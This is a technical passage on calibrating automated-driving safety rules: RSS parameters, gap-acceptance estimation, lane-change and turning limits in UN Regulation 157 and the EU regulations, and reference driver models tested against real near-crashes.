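Strict parameter values have drawbacks too, because they lead to long gaps and low speeds. Chai, Zeng and colleagues (2020) proposed changes to RSS for adaptive cruise control because its long following distances hurt traffic efficiency. Three of these researchers also helped calibrate RSS on the Shanghai Naturalistic Driving Study, as reported in *Calibration and evaluation of the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model of autonomous car-following maneuvers* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021).

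Some of the same researchers then changed the formula itself. In *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022) used 6,146 car-following episodes from Shanghai freeways, including 223 near-crashes. They replaced a_max with the rear car's acceleration a moment earlier, or with zero if that car was slowing down, and added a small gap for when the cars are stopped.

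They put both versions of the rule into two controllers. The intelligent driver model is a formula for how drivers adjust their speed to the car ahead, and model predictive control repeatedly plans a few moments ahead and carries out the first step. With the changed rule, cars drove faster on average and closer together. In the near-crashes, RSS made at least 80% of events less severe than they had been with the human driver. For most events, the average lowest TTC rose from 1.53 s to 3.44 s with the first controller and from 1.65 s to 4.08 s with the second. An earlier version of the work, *Performance and Safety Evaluation of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in Freeway Car-Following Scenarios* (Hassanin, Wang and Wu, 2021), reported that 88% of events were less severe.

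Testing a rule on near-crashes is much more demanding than checking it against uneventful traffic. But averages for "most" events leave out the rest, where a rule meant for worst cases may matter most.

The change also weakens the guarantee, because RSS's proof no longer covers a car that speeds up during its response time. With the Los Angeles values, assuming no acceleration cuts the gap at 30 m/s from 119 m to 58 m plus the standstill gap. Intel rejected a related idea, a shorter gap for cars that aren't planning to accelerate, for two reasons. The software would have to account for every unintended acceleration, such as rolling down a slope, and if a regulator adopted the formula, the full distance would apply whether or not the car was planning to accelerate.

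The new rule also made the controllers' acceleration unstable, so the researchers had to modify the controllers. The instability probably arose because the required gap now changes sharply when the car accelerates. With the Los Angeles values, accelerating at just 1 m/s² would raise the gap from 58 m to 73 m, so the car would have to slow down again almost at once.

### Different numbers, same distance

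A fit can match the recorded gaps well without finding the right parameters. At 30 m/s, the Los Angeles values for safe events require a gap of 119 m, but so does a different set, with a response time of 1.33 s, acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 4 and 8 m/s². If every car in a dataset drove at a steady 30 m/s, the two sets would fit equally well, however much data there was. They differ at 15 m/s, where the Los Angeles values require 66 m and the other set 47 m.

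An analyst can check whether the data determine the response time by running the search several times from different starting points. If the runs end with similar losses but very different response times, the data don't determine it. A value at the edge of its permitted range is another warning, because it may reflect the analyst's bound rather than the data.

Recordings of calm driving are the easiest to collect but the least useful for choosing between parameters. Singh and colleagues tried several safety measures with different braking and response values on highD, where the gap was over 20 m in 90.5% of the moments they examined. The choice of values made little difference there, but it made a large difference on recordings from track tests designed to produce near-collisions.

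Concentrating on dangerous events helps, but the samples are again small. Researchers have fitted RSS to nearly 400 conflicts with pedestrians from 8,000 trips in the Shanghai study, sorted into 16 basic scenarios. That averages about 25 conflicts per scenario, very few for estimating several parameters. A similar Shanghai study used 200 cut-ins in which TTC fell below 3 s. This selection leaves out close cut-ins where the other car pulled away, so the events can't be used to estimate how much room a harmless cut-in needs.

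### Moving the values to another road

When Singh and colleagues applied the Los Angeles values for safe events to highD, the rule classed far too many moments as unsafe. They attributed this to the values' long response time combined with the high speeds on German motorways. The values for critical events, with a response time close to zero, didn't cause this problem, but they allow a 6 m gap at 30 m/s.

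A jump in the share of flagged driving is the usual sign that parameter values from one road don't transfer to another, but it doesn't show which road has the safer drivers. German drivers might be following too closely for their speed, or the Los Angeles values might suit only the traffic they came from.

A mismatch is likely because the RSS formula doesn't directly include several things that affect how much room drivers leave. Li and Yang, in a thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, note that drivers adjust their headway to the road, traffic density, the type of vehicle ahead and the surrounding conditions. Fitting the formula to recorded driving folds these effects into the values for response time, acceleration and braking. For example, if people leave more room behind lorries because they can't see past them, a dataset with many lorries will produce a longer "response time" even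 if everybody reacts just as quickly.

An analyst could fit separate values for each kind of road, as *SafeCast* does. The rule would then match local traffic better, but it would also allow automated cars to follow closely in cities where human drivers do. Different values would be easier to defend for a wet road, where cars need more distance to stop, than for a city where drivers are just less patient.

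### What the loss function decides

Suppose five drivers at 30 m/s keep gaps of 15, 25, 40, 60 and 110 m, and an analyst wants one distance that fits them all.

| Loss | Best-fitting distance |
|---|---|
| Absolute difference | 40 m |
| Squared difference | 50 m |
| Absolute, with nine times the penalty when the rule is longer than the driver's gap | 15 m |
| Absolute, with nine times the penalty when the rule is shorter than the driver's gap | 110 m |

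All four are mathematically valid. The first gives the median, the second gives the mean, and the last two each favour one end of the range. Someone who dislikes disrupting traffic would choose the third, and someone who dislikes tailgating would choose the fourth. When a paper reports only the fitted values, this choice looks like a finding about drivers.

The Los Angeles researchers used the absolute difference as their loss, which on its own would put about half the recorded gaps below the rule. Their cross-checking conditions then shifted the result in one direction or the other. This loss is an odd choice for finding a minimum, because it fits the rule to the middle of the recorded gaps, while a minimum is supposed to mark the edge of acceptable driving.

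Elli suggests that the method can help regulators set "the desired level of risk" from real-world data. To show regulators the consequences of each set of parameter values, an analyst could apply the method to recordings from more than one city and report how much ordinary driving the rule would forbid, how many near-crashes it would have made less severe and how much it would reduce road capacity. Regulators would still have to choose the level of risk themselves, because fitting the values to recorded driving does not determine it.

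## Deriving rules for merging and turning from the gaps people accept

A driver waiting to turn across oncoming traffic has to accept or refuse each gap as it comes. Traffic engineers call this decision gap acceptance. A wrong choice is hard to undo, whereas a driver following another car can correct the distance at any moment. Engineers usually measure gaps at junctions in seconds, from one vehicle passing a point to the next one reaching it, but often use metres for lane changes.

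In an unprotected turn, no signal stops oncoming traffic, so the car has to be out of the way before the next vehicle arrives. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) gives the unprotected left turn the highest safety load of 21 driving behaviours. The car also has to allow for pedestrians on the crossing, the traffic signal and anyone turning left from the opposite side.

Entering a roundabout is simpler because the traffic comes from one direction and is fairly slow. Changing lanes means fitting between two moving cars, so the difference in speed matters as well as the length of the gap. Pedestrians can use a "rolling" gap, crossing one lane at a time as each clears.

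### Estimating a critical gap

The critical gap is the shortest gap a driver would accept, and no recording shows it directly. If a driver refuses a gap of 4 s and then accepts one of 7 s, their critical gap is between the two. If a driver accepts the first gap, of 12 s, the recording shows only that their critical gap is no more than 12 s.

Analysts therefore have to estimate critical gaps, and the method affects the answer. Suppose a camera records five drivers, each waiting to turn:

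| Driver | Gaps refused | Gap accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 s | 4 s |
| B | 3 s | 6 s |
| C | 4 s | 6 s |
| D | 3 s, 4 s | 7 s |
| E | 6 s, 6 s | 8 s |

Raff's 1950 method finds the length at which drivers refused as many longer gaps as they accepted shorter ones. At a length just below 6 s, two refused gaps are longer (both driver E's) and one accepted gap is shorter (driver A's). At a length just above 6 s, none of the refused gaps are longer and three accepted gaps are shorter. The counts cross at 6 s, so that is the estimate.

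Maximum likelihood starts by assuming a shape for the spread of critical gaps, such as a normal curve. For each driver, the analyst calculates the probability that a critical gap drawn from the curve would lie between the longest gap the driver refused and the one they accepted. Multiplying these probabilities gives

L = [F(a₁) − F(r₁)] × [F(a₂) − F(r₂)] × …

where r is a driver's longest refused gap, a is the accepted gap, and F(t) is the share of critical gaps shorter than t. The analyst then chooses the curve that makes L largest. For these five drivers it has a mean of 5.0 s and a standard deviation of about 1.2 s.

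A logit model ignores who made each decision. It treats the table as 12 separate choices and fits an S-shaped curve for the probability of accepting a gap of length t:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(t − m)))

Here m is the gap that drivers accept half the time, and b sets how steep the curve is. In the best fit, m is about 5.5 s.

The same 12 decisions give a critical gap of 5.0, 5.5 or 6.0 s, depending on the method. Driver E's second refusal causes much of the difference. It adds nothing to the maximum likelihood estimate, because the first refusal already showed that E wants more than 6 s, but the other two methods count both refusals. If E had refused only one 6 s gap, Raff's counts would be equal anywhere between 4 and 6 s. Cautious drivers refuse more gaps, so a method that counts every refusal gives them more weight.

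Maximum likelihood avoids this problem but assumes that each driver has one fixed critical gap, so it can't account for someone who refuses a 7 s gap and then accepts a 5 s one. *Generalized gap acceptance models for unsignalized intersections* (2018) allows for such drivers by letting the critical gap vary at random from one attempt to the next. Miller's model, described in *Can Global Optimization Strategy Outperform Myopic Strategy for Bayesian Parameter Estimation?* (2020), gives each driver a critical gap and a second number for how erratic they are. An experimenter can estimate both by showing the same person many gaps, which isn't possible with camera recordings from a junction.

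### How long the gaps are

At junctions with stop signs, typical critical gaps are about 6 s for drivers crossing the main road and about 4 s for those merging into it, according to *Fast Long-Term Multi-Scenario Prediction for Maneuver Planning at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024). Merging drivers need a shorter gap because they can speed up in front of the next car instead of having to clear its path. Roundabout entry is a kind of merging, so 4 s is probably the better guide there.

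People accept much smaller gaps when changing lanes. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* cites an analysis of more than 3,000 lane changes in which the median accepted gap was about 8 m and depended strongly on relative speed. At 30 m/s, a car covers 8 m in 0.27 s.

*A probabilistic model for pedestrian gap acceptance behavior at uncontrolled midblock crosswalks* (2021) fits a logit model to pedestrians crossing away from junctions, with the gap and several other factors as inputs. Each extra second of gap adds 2.021 to the model's score, which multiplies the odds of crossing by about 7.5. A driver who yields adds 1.854, about the same as 0.9 s of extra gap.

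These figures are averages over drivers, places and conditions. For example, *From Operational Design Domain to Action* requires an automated car to wait for a longer gap before turning left when visibility is poor. Critical gaps probably vary by country too. The RSS values fitted in Los Angeles worked badly on German motorways, and there is no obvious reason critical gaps would transfer better.

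Impatient drivers may accept shorter gaps the longer they wait, and some traffic models include this. The effect of waiting is harder to study, because the people who wait longest in a recording are often those who refused the most gaps, like driver E, who then took the longest gap of the five. Comparing long waits with short ones therefore mixes the effects of impatience and caution. An analyst has to follow the same drivers through several refusals to separate the two effects.

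### Why an accepted gap may not be a safe one

The simplest rule would let an automated car take any gap longer than the average critical gap, which is 5.0 s in the invented dataset. Half of the drivers would refuse a gap of that length, and 95% of them would accept one of about 7 s. The average *accepted* gap is a worse guide, because it depends on which gaps occur in the traffic. On a quiet road, everyone may accept gaps of 20 s, although they would have taken much shorter ones.

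The minimum gap in the rule also shouldn't shrink because human drivers become impatient. If drivers accept a 6 s gap on arrival but a 4 s gap after waiting a minute, the later crossing is more dangerous, because the car takes just as long to clear the road. Olleja, writing about driver-assistance systems, calls it "problematic" to use observed behaviour as the only basis for a safety target.

An engineer can instead start from the time the manoeuvre takes. Suppose a car turning from a standstill has to travel 15 m before its rear bumper clears the oncoming lane. At 2 m/s², this takes √(2 × 15 ÷ 2) = 3.9 s. A 6 s gap would leave about 2 s to spare, while driver A's 4 s gap would leave 0.1 s. A loaded van that accelerates at 1 m/s² needs 5.5 s, so a 6 s gap would leave it only 0.5 s.

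The rule would then be

required gap = response time + time to clear + margin

With a response time of 0.5 s and a margin of 2 s, the car needs a gap of 6.4 s and the van needs 8.0 s. Recordings still help, for instance by showing how often oncoming drivers speed up, but somebody has to justify the margin separately.

Driver A may still have crossed comfortably because the oncoming driver slowed down. At 50 km/h, a car that is 4 s away is 56 m away. If its driver reacts after one second and brakes at 2 m/s², the car takes 5.4 s to arrive, and A has 1.5 s to spare instead of 0.1 s. A dataset that lists only the initial gap and the outcome would count 4 s as safe, even though most of A's margin came from the other driver's braking.

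An analyst can replay each recorded turn with the oncoming car held at its original speed. If the cars collide in the replay, the turn was safe only because the oncoming driver gave way. Removing all such turns from the data would produce a very cautious rule, because drivers in dense traffic expect each other to slow down a little. An automated car that never relied on this could wait a long time. The rule therefore needs a limit on how much the car may make others brake, and recorded gaps alone don't provide one.

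Crashes are too rare to show whether the gaps people accept are safe. Suppose a camera records 10,000 turns into gaps of about 5 s, and none ends in a crash. At 95% confidence, the true crash rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a driver who made two such turns a day would crash about once every four and a half years.

*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* cites recordings in which rear-end near-crashes during gap acceptance clustered where time to collision (TTC) fell below 2 s. Since near-crashes leave out drivers who reacted too late to avoid a crash, 2 s may be too low a minimum.

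### The lane-change limit in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems. Under the text from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), a system making an ordinary lane change should aim not to make an approaching car slow down. If traffic makes slowing necessary, the system may not make that car brake harder than 3.0 m/s². The gap between the two cars must also never be shorter than the distance the automated car travels in one second.

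The calculation gives the other driver some time to react. They start braking 0.4 s after the lane change begins if the system had already been moving sideways for at least a second with the whole width of the approaching car in view. Otherwise the delay is 1.4 s. If the approaching car is faster by Δv, the automated car's speed is v, and the delay is B, the required gap is

Δv·B + Δv²/(2 × 3.0) + v × 1.0

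For an automated car at 100 km/h and another approaching from behind at 130 km/h, this gives 43 m with the shorter delay and 51 m with the longer one. When the car behind is no faster, it must be at least one second back at its own speed. The median gap that people accepted, 8 m, would meet this requirement only if the car behind were doing less than about 29 km/h.

The braking limit is 25 times the average of 0.12 m/s² that Lu and colleagues found in close cut-ins. It therefore allows a level of braking that human drivers seldom impose on others, although the required gaps are much longer than the ones human drivers accept.

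If the sensors detect nothing behind, the system must assume that a car is just beyond their range, travelling at 30 km/h over the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. If the assumed speed is 160 km/h, an automated car travelling at 100 km/h needs sensors that reach at least 81 m back. They would need to reach 168 m for a car approaching at 200 km/h, which happens on German motorways without a speed limit. In 2025 the countries applying the regulation adopted a change described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025). The change limits ordinary lane changes to roads where the system can assess and handle the speed of approaching vehicles.

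The limits are looser when the car has to come to a safe stop, for instance after a fault. The car behind may then have to brake at up to 3.7 m/s², and the one-second gap falls to half a second if the car is moving towards a slower lane or the hard shoulder. With the shorter delay, the 43 m in the example becomes 27 m. The looser limits make sense if staying in a fast lane with a fault is more dangerous than making someone brake.

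### The turning and merging limits in the EU

The first draft of the European rules used a fixed time to collision (TTC) of 4 s for turning, crossing and changing lanes. Elli and Weast (2021), in *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements*, objected that this ignores the cars' absolute speeds. If one car is 1 m/s faster than the other, a TTC of 4 s is a gap of 4 m, whether they are moving slowly through town or driving at 25 m/s. The rule could also require too large a gap in a city. A car in a lane moving at 20 km/h would need a gap of 33 m, about a third of a typical city block, to move in front of a car doing 50 km/h.

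Elli and Weast proposed formulas based on RSS instead. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, uses the same formulas with more cautious numbers. For a turn across oncoming traffic, or for crossing a main road, the other vehicle's TTC to the point where the paths cross must never fall below

v/(2β) + ρ

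where v is that vehicle's speed, β is 3 m/s² and ρ is a reaction time of 1.5 s. Multiplying this by v gives the distance the other driver needs to react and stop.

| Speed of the other vehicle | Minimum TTC | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 2.9 s | 24 m |
| 50 km/h | 3.8 s | 53 m |
| 70 km/h | 4.7 s | 92 m |
| 100 km/h | 6.1 s | 170 m |

The limit is looser than the draft's 4 s below 54 km/h and stricter above that speed. Elli and Weast's example, with braking of 6 m/s² and a reaction time of one second, would have allowed 1.7 s at 30 km/h. They said their rule would avoid forcing the other driver into unwanted braking, but it wouldn't if the turn took longer than 1.7 s. The other car would then have to slow down, possibly so hard that most people would call it an emergency stop.

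The final rule's strictness depends on when the limit applies. If it applies only as the automated car enters the junction, a gap of 3.8 s is enough at 50 km/h, but the car in the earlier example takes 3.9 s to clear the lane, so the oncoming driver would have to slow down. If the limit applies until the car is clear, the gap on entry has to be 3.9 + 3.8 = 7.7 s, well above the typical human figure of 6 s. The words "never falls below" seem to support the stricter reading. Under the regulation, traffic with priority also shouldn't have to slow down, with an exception for oncoming traffic only if the traffic density justifies it.

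For merging after a turn, the minimum TTC is (v_e + v_a)/(2β) + ρ, where v_e is the automated car's speed and v_a is the approaching car's. If the automated car merges at 20 km/h in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the minimum TTC is 4.7 s, which corresponds to a distance of 40 m. That is more than the 33 m that Elli and Weast called impractical for a lane change at the same speeds.

The formula also has the same fault they found in the fixed limit. If both cars travel at the same speed, TTC is undefined, so any gap satisfies the formula, even one metre. Regulation 157's one-second rule prevents this for lane changes, and the EU regulation applies Regulation 157's parameters to lane changes and motorway entry. For merging at a junction, a regulator would have to rely on the general duty to keep an appropriate distance.

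These limits apply on dry roads where no more specific traffic rule exists. A manufacturer may use other values if it documents them and shows that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) replaced the diagram for turning and crossing but left the numbers unchanged.

### When a car waits too long

A longer required gap makes each turn safer but also makes the car wait. If vehicles on the main road arrive at random, the average wait for a gap of length t is

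(e^(qt) − 1)/q − t

where q is the number of vehicles per second.

| Required gap | Average wait, 600 vehicles an hour | Average wait, 1,200 vehicles an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 3 s | 8 s |
| 6 s | 4 s | 13 s |
| 7 s | 6 s | 21 s |
| 8 s | 9 s | 32 s |
| 10 s | 16 s | 71 s |

A cautious rule adds little delay on the quieter road. On the busier one, requiring a gap of 10 s instead of 6 s raises the average wait from 13 s to over a minute, and everyone behind has to wait as well. Real traffic often comes in groups, especially near traffic lights, so actual waits will differ.

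Hesitation on a motorway slip road can create the danger it is meant to avoid. Suppose the traffic is moving at 100 km/h, the joining car accelerates at 2 m/s², and nobody else changes speed. If the car joins at 80 km/h, it needs to move in 36 m ahead of the vehicle behind to be one second in front when it reaches that vehicle's speed. If it has stopped at the end of the slip road to wait for a better gap, it needs 221 m. The EU regulation therefore requires the car to adapt its speed to the traffic when it enters a motorway.

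Hesitation can also cause rear-end crashes. The driver behind a car waiting to turn is often watching the oncoming traffic too, and may set off on seeing a usable gap, expecting the car in front to go. If the car in front hadn't moved, a driver accelerating at 2 m/s² from two metres back would hit it in 1.4 s.

It is hard to know how many crashes happen this way, because a report that a stationary car was hit from behind doesn't show whether most people would already have gone. Researchers would have to compare how often automated and human-driven cars are hit from behind at the same junctions, and check which gaps the automated cars had refused. Developers also have little reason to look for the problem, because the driver behind is usually blamed.

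A cautious driving system can still misjudge gaps. Liu and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe on 273 simulated unprotected left turns. Before the cars' paths crossed, the system's behaviour was "ultra-conservative" in 66% of runs and "aggressive" in 10%, and seven runs ended in a collision. It also crashed in eight of 120 attempts to merge into a roundabout and in about a third of its right turns. On average the software would look cautious, even though it sometimes went when it should have waited. Autoware is research software, so these figures are poor evidence about commercial fleets.

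Regulators have begun to treat obstructing traffic as a failure in itself. The 2022 EU regulation lists avoiding disruption to traffic flow as an example of how a car should adapt to its surroundings. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted Regulation No. 185 on automated driving systems (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The guidance drafted for it explains what counts as "unreasonable disruption" to traffic.

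In April 2026 the United Kingdom proposed revising that guidance, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. The old wording could have suggested that a car broke the rule whenever it made others adjust their speed. The revision makes clear that cars are allowed normal interactions such as joining from a slip road, slowing for traffic lights or waiting at an unprotected turn.

These examples protect a car that waits for a reasonable gap, but they don't settle how long it may wait. Recorded gaps are more useful for deciding this than for setting a safe minimum. If nearly every driver at a junction accepts a gap of 8 s in dry weather, and an automated car with similar acceleration keeps refusing gaps of 10 s, it is probably holding people up for very little extra safety.

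## Building a model driver and testing it against real near-crashes

Rules for following distance and gaps mostly keep a car out of danger. They are less useful for deciding what a car should be able to handle once someone else has put it in danger, for instance by cutting in so late that even a good driver might not slow down in time.

One common answer is that an automated driving system (ADS) should avoid any crash that a good human driver could have avoided. UN Regulation 157 forbids a system to cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and it uses a competent and careful human driver to decide what is preventable. Nobody can send a real careful driver into a thousand dangerous cut-ins, so engineers use a reference driver, which is a computer model of a human driver. The procedure has four steps:

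1. Describe a dangerous situation in numbers, such as the two cars' speeds, the gap between them and how fast the other car moves sideways.
2. Simulate it with the reference driver in control of the car behind.
3. If the reference driver avoids a collision, class the situation as preventable. The ADS then has to avoid a collision too.
4. If the reference driver crashes, class the situation as unpreventable. The ADS only has to make the crash less severe.

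The standard is a minimum, and UNECE acknowledges in its text that automated systems may avoid some crashes that people can't. An authority can run thousands of these simulations without waiting for a fleet to drive billions of kilometres.

Sorting situations into preventable and unpreventable oversimplifies real driving, though. If 70% of careful drivers would escape a particular cut-in, a model with a typical reaction time classifies it as preventable, while a model with a slow reaction time classifies it as unpreventable. Small choices in the model therefore determine which crashes a manufacturer is held responsible for.

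### The competent and careful driver model

The regulation offers two reference drivers as guidance. Japan proposed the competent and careful driver model (CCDM), which its designers based on a large collection of recorded traffic and on general assumptions about how people drive. In a cut-in, it works as follows:

- It ignores the other car until that car's centre is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane, because cars normally wander that much.
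- It then takes 0.4 s to recognise the risk and another 0.75 s to start braking.
- It brakes only if time to collision (TTC) is under 2 s.
- Its braking builds up over 0.6 s to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s², and stays there.

The CCDM also covers cut-outs, in which the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower or stationary vehicle, and sudden braking by the car ahead. In a cut-out, the model treats a headway under 2 s as dangerous. In sudden braking, the 0.4 s period starts once the lead car's deceleration exceeds 5 m/s².

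Suppose an automated car is closing on another at 30 km/h (8.3 m/s), and the other car drifts past the 0.375 m limit when TTC is exactly 2 s. The gap is then 16.7 m. It shrinks by 9.6 m during the 1.15 s delay, by another 4.5 m while the braking builds up, and by a further 2.4 m before the speeds match. The CCDM avoids the collision by about 0.1 m, so this cut-in is preventable.

At a closing speed of 40 km/h, the gap starts at 22.2 m and shrinks by 12.8 m during the delay. Braking needs 11.3 m but only 9.4 m is left, so the cars collide at a closing speed of about 19 km/h. Even braking harder, at the 0.85 g the regulation allows once the two cars are fully in line, wouldn't prevent the collision. The cut-in is therefore unpreventable, as is any other first noticed at a TTC of 2 s with a closing speed above about 31 km/h.

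The result also depends on how a programmer interprets the regulation. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2024) describes the CCDM as braking 0.6 s after TTC falls below 2 s. If 0.6 s were the whole delay, the car closing at 40 km/h would avoid the crash with about 4 m to spare.

### The regulation's own cut-in rule

Regulation 157 also contains a direct rule for cut-ins that doesn't mention a human driver. The system must avoid a collision if TTC is greater than

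v/(2 × 6) + 0.35

where v is the closing speed in metres per second. This gives the system 0.35 s to respond and assumes that it then brakes at 6 m/s². The table compares the distance each standard needs with the gap at a TTC of 2 s.

| Closing speed | Gap at a TTC of 2 s | Distance the CCDM needs | Distance under the direct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 11.1 m | 10.0 m | 4.5 m |
| 30 km/h | 16.7 m | 16.5 m | 8.7 m |
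| 40 km/h | 22.2 m | 24.1 m | 14.2 m |
| 60 km/h | 33.3 m | 42.3 m | 29.0 m |

The direct rule looks much stricter because it measures TTC later, when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 m over the lane marking. With lanes 3.5 m wide and a car 1.9 m wide, the other car must move about 0.7 m further sideways to reach that point after leaving the CCDM's 0.375 m zone. If it moves sideways at 1 m/s and the closing speed is 40 km/h, the gap shrinks in that time from 22.2 m to about 14.2 m, which is almost exactly the distance in the last column, so the two standards nearly agree.

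The direct rule and the CCDM give different results when the other car changes lanes more slowly. If it moves sideways at 0.5 m/s and the closing speed is 30 km/h, the gap is 4.6 m when its tyre reaches the measuring point. That is below the direct rule's threshold of 8.7 m, so the rule doesn't require the system to avoid this collision, although the CCDM would avoid it. The rule also applies only if the other car holds a steady speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s. Outside these conditions, the system still has to do at least as well as a competent and careful driver, and the reference drivers are the guide to how well such a driver would do.

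### The Fuzzy Safety Model

The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), had doubts about the Japanese model from the start. In the presentation *Safety assurance of automated driving systems*, Ciuffo, Mattas and Galassi (2020) complained that nobody had properly validated the model and that it would be hard to extend to other situations. They also questioned how well its "attentive driver" represented real drivers, and objected that it did not account for what modern technology could add.

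In their simulations of cut-ins, the CCDM and the direct rule were roughly equivalent, though the CCDM classed fewer situations as preventable. A model based on RSS set a much more demanding standard than either. They suggested that, at first, a crash should count as unpreventable only if both the CCDM and the RSS model failed to avoid it.

The simulations also showed that braking isn't always the right response. In some cut-ins at a closing speed of 50 km/h, the CCDM didn't brake and the other car ended up behind it without a collision, while the RSS model started braking and crashed. Ciuffo and colleagues called the CCDM's outcome unrealistic, but it still counted as an avoided crash.

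JRC researchers then developed the Fuzzy Safety Model (FSM), which regulators later added to Regulation 157. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022) argues that the older models either do nothing or brake fully, whereas a defensive driver eases off early to avoid an emergency. Adding this anticipation left many fewer situations unpreventable.

The FSM first checks whether the other car could move into its path before the automated car has gone past. It considers reacting if

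side gap ÷ sideways speed < (gap ahead + length of both cars) ÷ closing speed + 0.1 s

It then sets how hard to brake based on the distance between the cars. "Fuzzy" refers to fuzzy logic, which lets a situation be partly safe instead of either safe or unsafe. The first score is based on what would happen if the other car suddenly braked at 7 m/s². It is 0 when the gap would allow comfortable braking at 4 m/s² and rises to 1 as the gap shrinks to a distance that would require 6 m/s². As this score rises, the model's braking increases from 0 to 4 m/s². The second score rises from 0 to 1 as a collision becomes imminent even if the other car keeps its speed, and it increases the braking from 4 to 6 m/s².

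If the automated car is travelling at 100 km/h and the other at 60 km/h, the formulas give these values:

| Gap | Braking the FSM calls for |
|---|---|
| More than 101 m | None |
| 84 m | 2 m/s² |
| 24 to 67 m | 4 m/s² |
| 21 m | 5 m/s² |
| Less than 19 m | 6 m/s² |

The closing speed here is 40 km/h, the same as when the CCDM crashed. If the other car moves sideways at 1 m/s, the FSM detects the cut-in about 0.4 s earlier than the CCDM because it doesn't wait for the car to leave the 0.375 m zone. Its reaction time is 0.75 s, compared with 1.15 s for the CCDM. When the FSM starts braking, it has about 18 m left and needs about 13 m, so the same cut-in is preventable even though the FSM has weaker brakes.

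The drawback of reacting so early is that the FSM may respond to cars that aren't changing lanes. A car 95 m ahead and 1.6 m to the side, moving sideways at 0.17 m/s, would pass the FSM's first check, and the FSM would brake at about 0.75 m/s². That sideways speed is within the normal range for lane-keeping, and few people would slow down for such a slight drift by a car that far away.

### Thirty-eight near-crashes

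The JRC researchers had compared the models on highD's recordings of ordinary motorway traffic. These recordings can show whether a model brakes unnecessarily, but not whether it can handle an emergency. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024; journal version 2025) tested this by putting both models into real near-crashes from SHRP 2.

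They started with 685 events in which another vehicle had changed lanes or merged in front of a volunteer's car. All but three were near-crashes. Most of the events dropped out before the simulations:

| Stage | Events left |
|---|---|
| All events matching the search | 685 |
| The first 209 near-crashes with complete data, which was all an earlier project had the resources to review | 209 |
| After removing very slow traffic, bends, drivers who steered away or were distracted, cut-ins that looked harmless, and unusable recordings | 51 |
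| After removing 11 events too obscured to reconstruct and two with no clear start to the braking | 38 |

For each of the 38 events, the researchers reconstructed both cars' movements and used counterfactual simulation to remove the driver's response. They held the volunteer's car at a constant speed from the moment it first slowed at 0.2 m/s². The other car followed its recorded path whatever the car behind it did. Each model ran separately on these altered events and took control of the volunteer's car when it triggered braking.

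If nobody had responded, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash, and in the other 14 the cars would have missed each other.

| | Human drivers | CCDM | FSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in which they braked | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Median start of braking, compared with the human | – | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Braked while the other car was still fully in its lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |
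| Median position of the other car when they braked | 0.23 m short of the line | 0.24 m over it | 0.30 m short of the line |

The CCDM braked in 34 events, and in 27 of them it braked later than the human driver. It did not brake in the other four events, none of which ended in a crash. In three of these, the time to collision (TTC) was still above 2 s when the model's reaction time ended, and the other car then accelerated away. In the fourth, the automated car was already overtaking.

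In all three events where the CCDM crashed, the other car moved sideways quickly. The model always waits 1.15 s after a car leaves the 0.375 m zone. By then, in a 3.5 m lane, the nearest side of a car moving sideways at 0.5 m/s is about 15 cm over the line, while a car moving at 2 m/s is almost entirely across. People respond sooner when a situation develops quickly, at least in rear-end conflicts, and Olleja and colleagues think the same probably applies to cut-ins.

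The FSM avoided every crash but braked earlier than the human driver in 28 of the 38 events, and more than two seconds earlier in five. In one event it braked for a car that was still two lanes away. The researchers concluded that the CCDM seemed neither competent nor careful, and that the FSM might be too careful.

### How good the human drivers were

The human drivers' record is perfect partly because the researchers left crashes out of the sample. This probably makes little difference, because only three of the original 685 events were crashes. The CCDM's crash rate is much less certain. It crashed in three of the 24 events that needed a response, or 12.5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 32%.

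The drivers weren't an especially careful group either. About 66% were under 35 and 34% were under 25, compared with 32% and 13% of licensed American drivers. SHRP 2's search for harsh braking may also have missed drivers who saw the cut-in coming and slowed gently. But it would also have missed drivers who never noticed the danger, and the researchers removed those whose distraction had contributed to the event.

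Olleja and colleagues aren't certain of the net direction of these biases, but they think the 38 drivers were probably about average or slightly worse. If so, a competent and careful driver should have braked earlier than they did, which makes the CCDM's delay look worse and some of the FSM's early braking look reasonable. Even then, braking two seconds earlier for a car that has barely moved is hard to defend as a model of human driving.

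The study has limits besides video quality. The researchers reconstructed only two vehicles in each event, so they can't rule out that a driver braked for something else. They also didn't estimate injuries, although a model that brakes too late to avoid a crash may still make it much less serious. Because they excluded drivers who steered away, the results apply only to braking.

If the reference driver used for approval is too slow, a manufacturer can describe a crash as unpreventable even though ordinary drivers would have avoided it, and if it is too quick, the authority may demand more than any human could do. For example, a car might drift slightly towards the next lane, straighten up, and then swerve across two seconds later. The FSM may already have slowed down because of the drift and so avoid the crash, whereas a careful human would have had no reason to slow down and would crash.

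That is only a problem if the standard is supposed to describe human drivers. A regulator might demand more than a human could do, because machines don't get tired and can watch every car at once. But the regulation's standard is justified by reference to a competent and careful driver, so a standard beyond human ability would need a different justification. A manufacturer might also copy the FSM's early braking to be sure of meeting the standard, which could make its cars annoying to ride in and harder for the drivers behind to predict.

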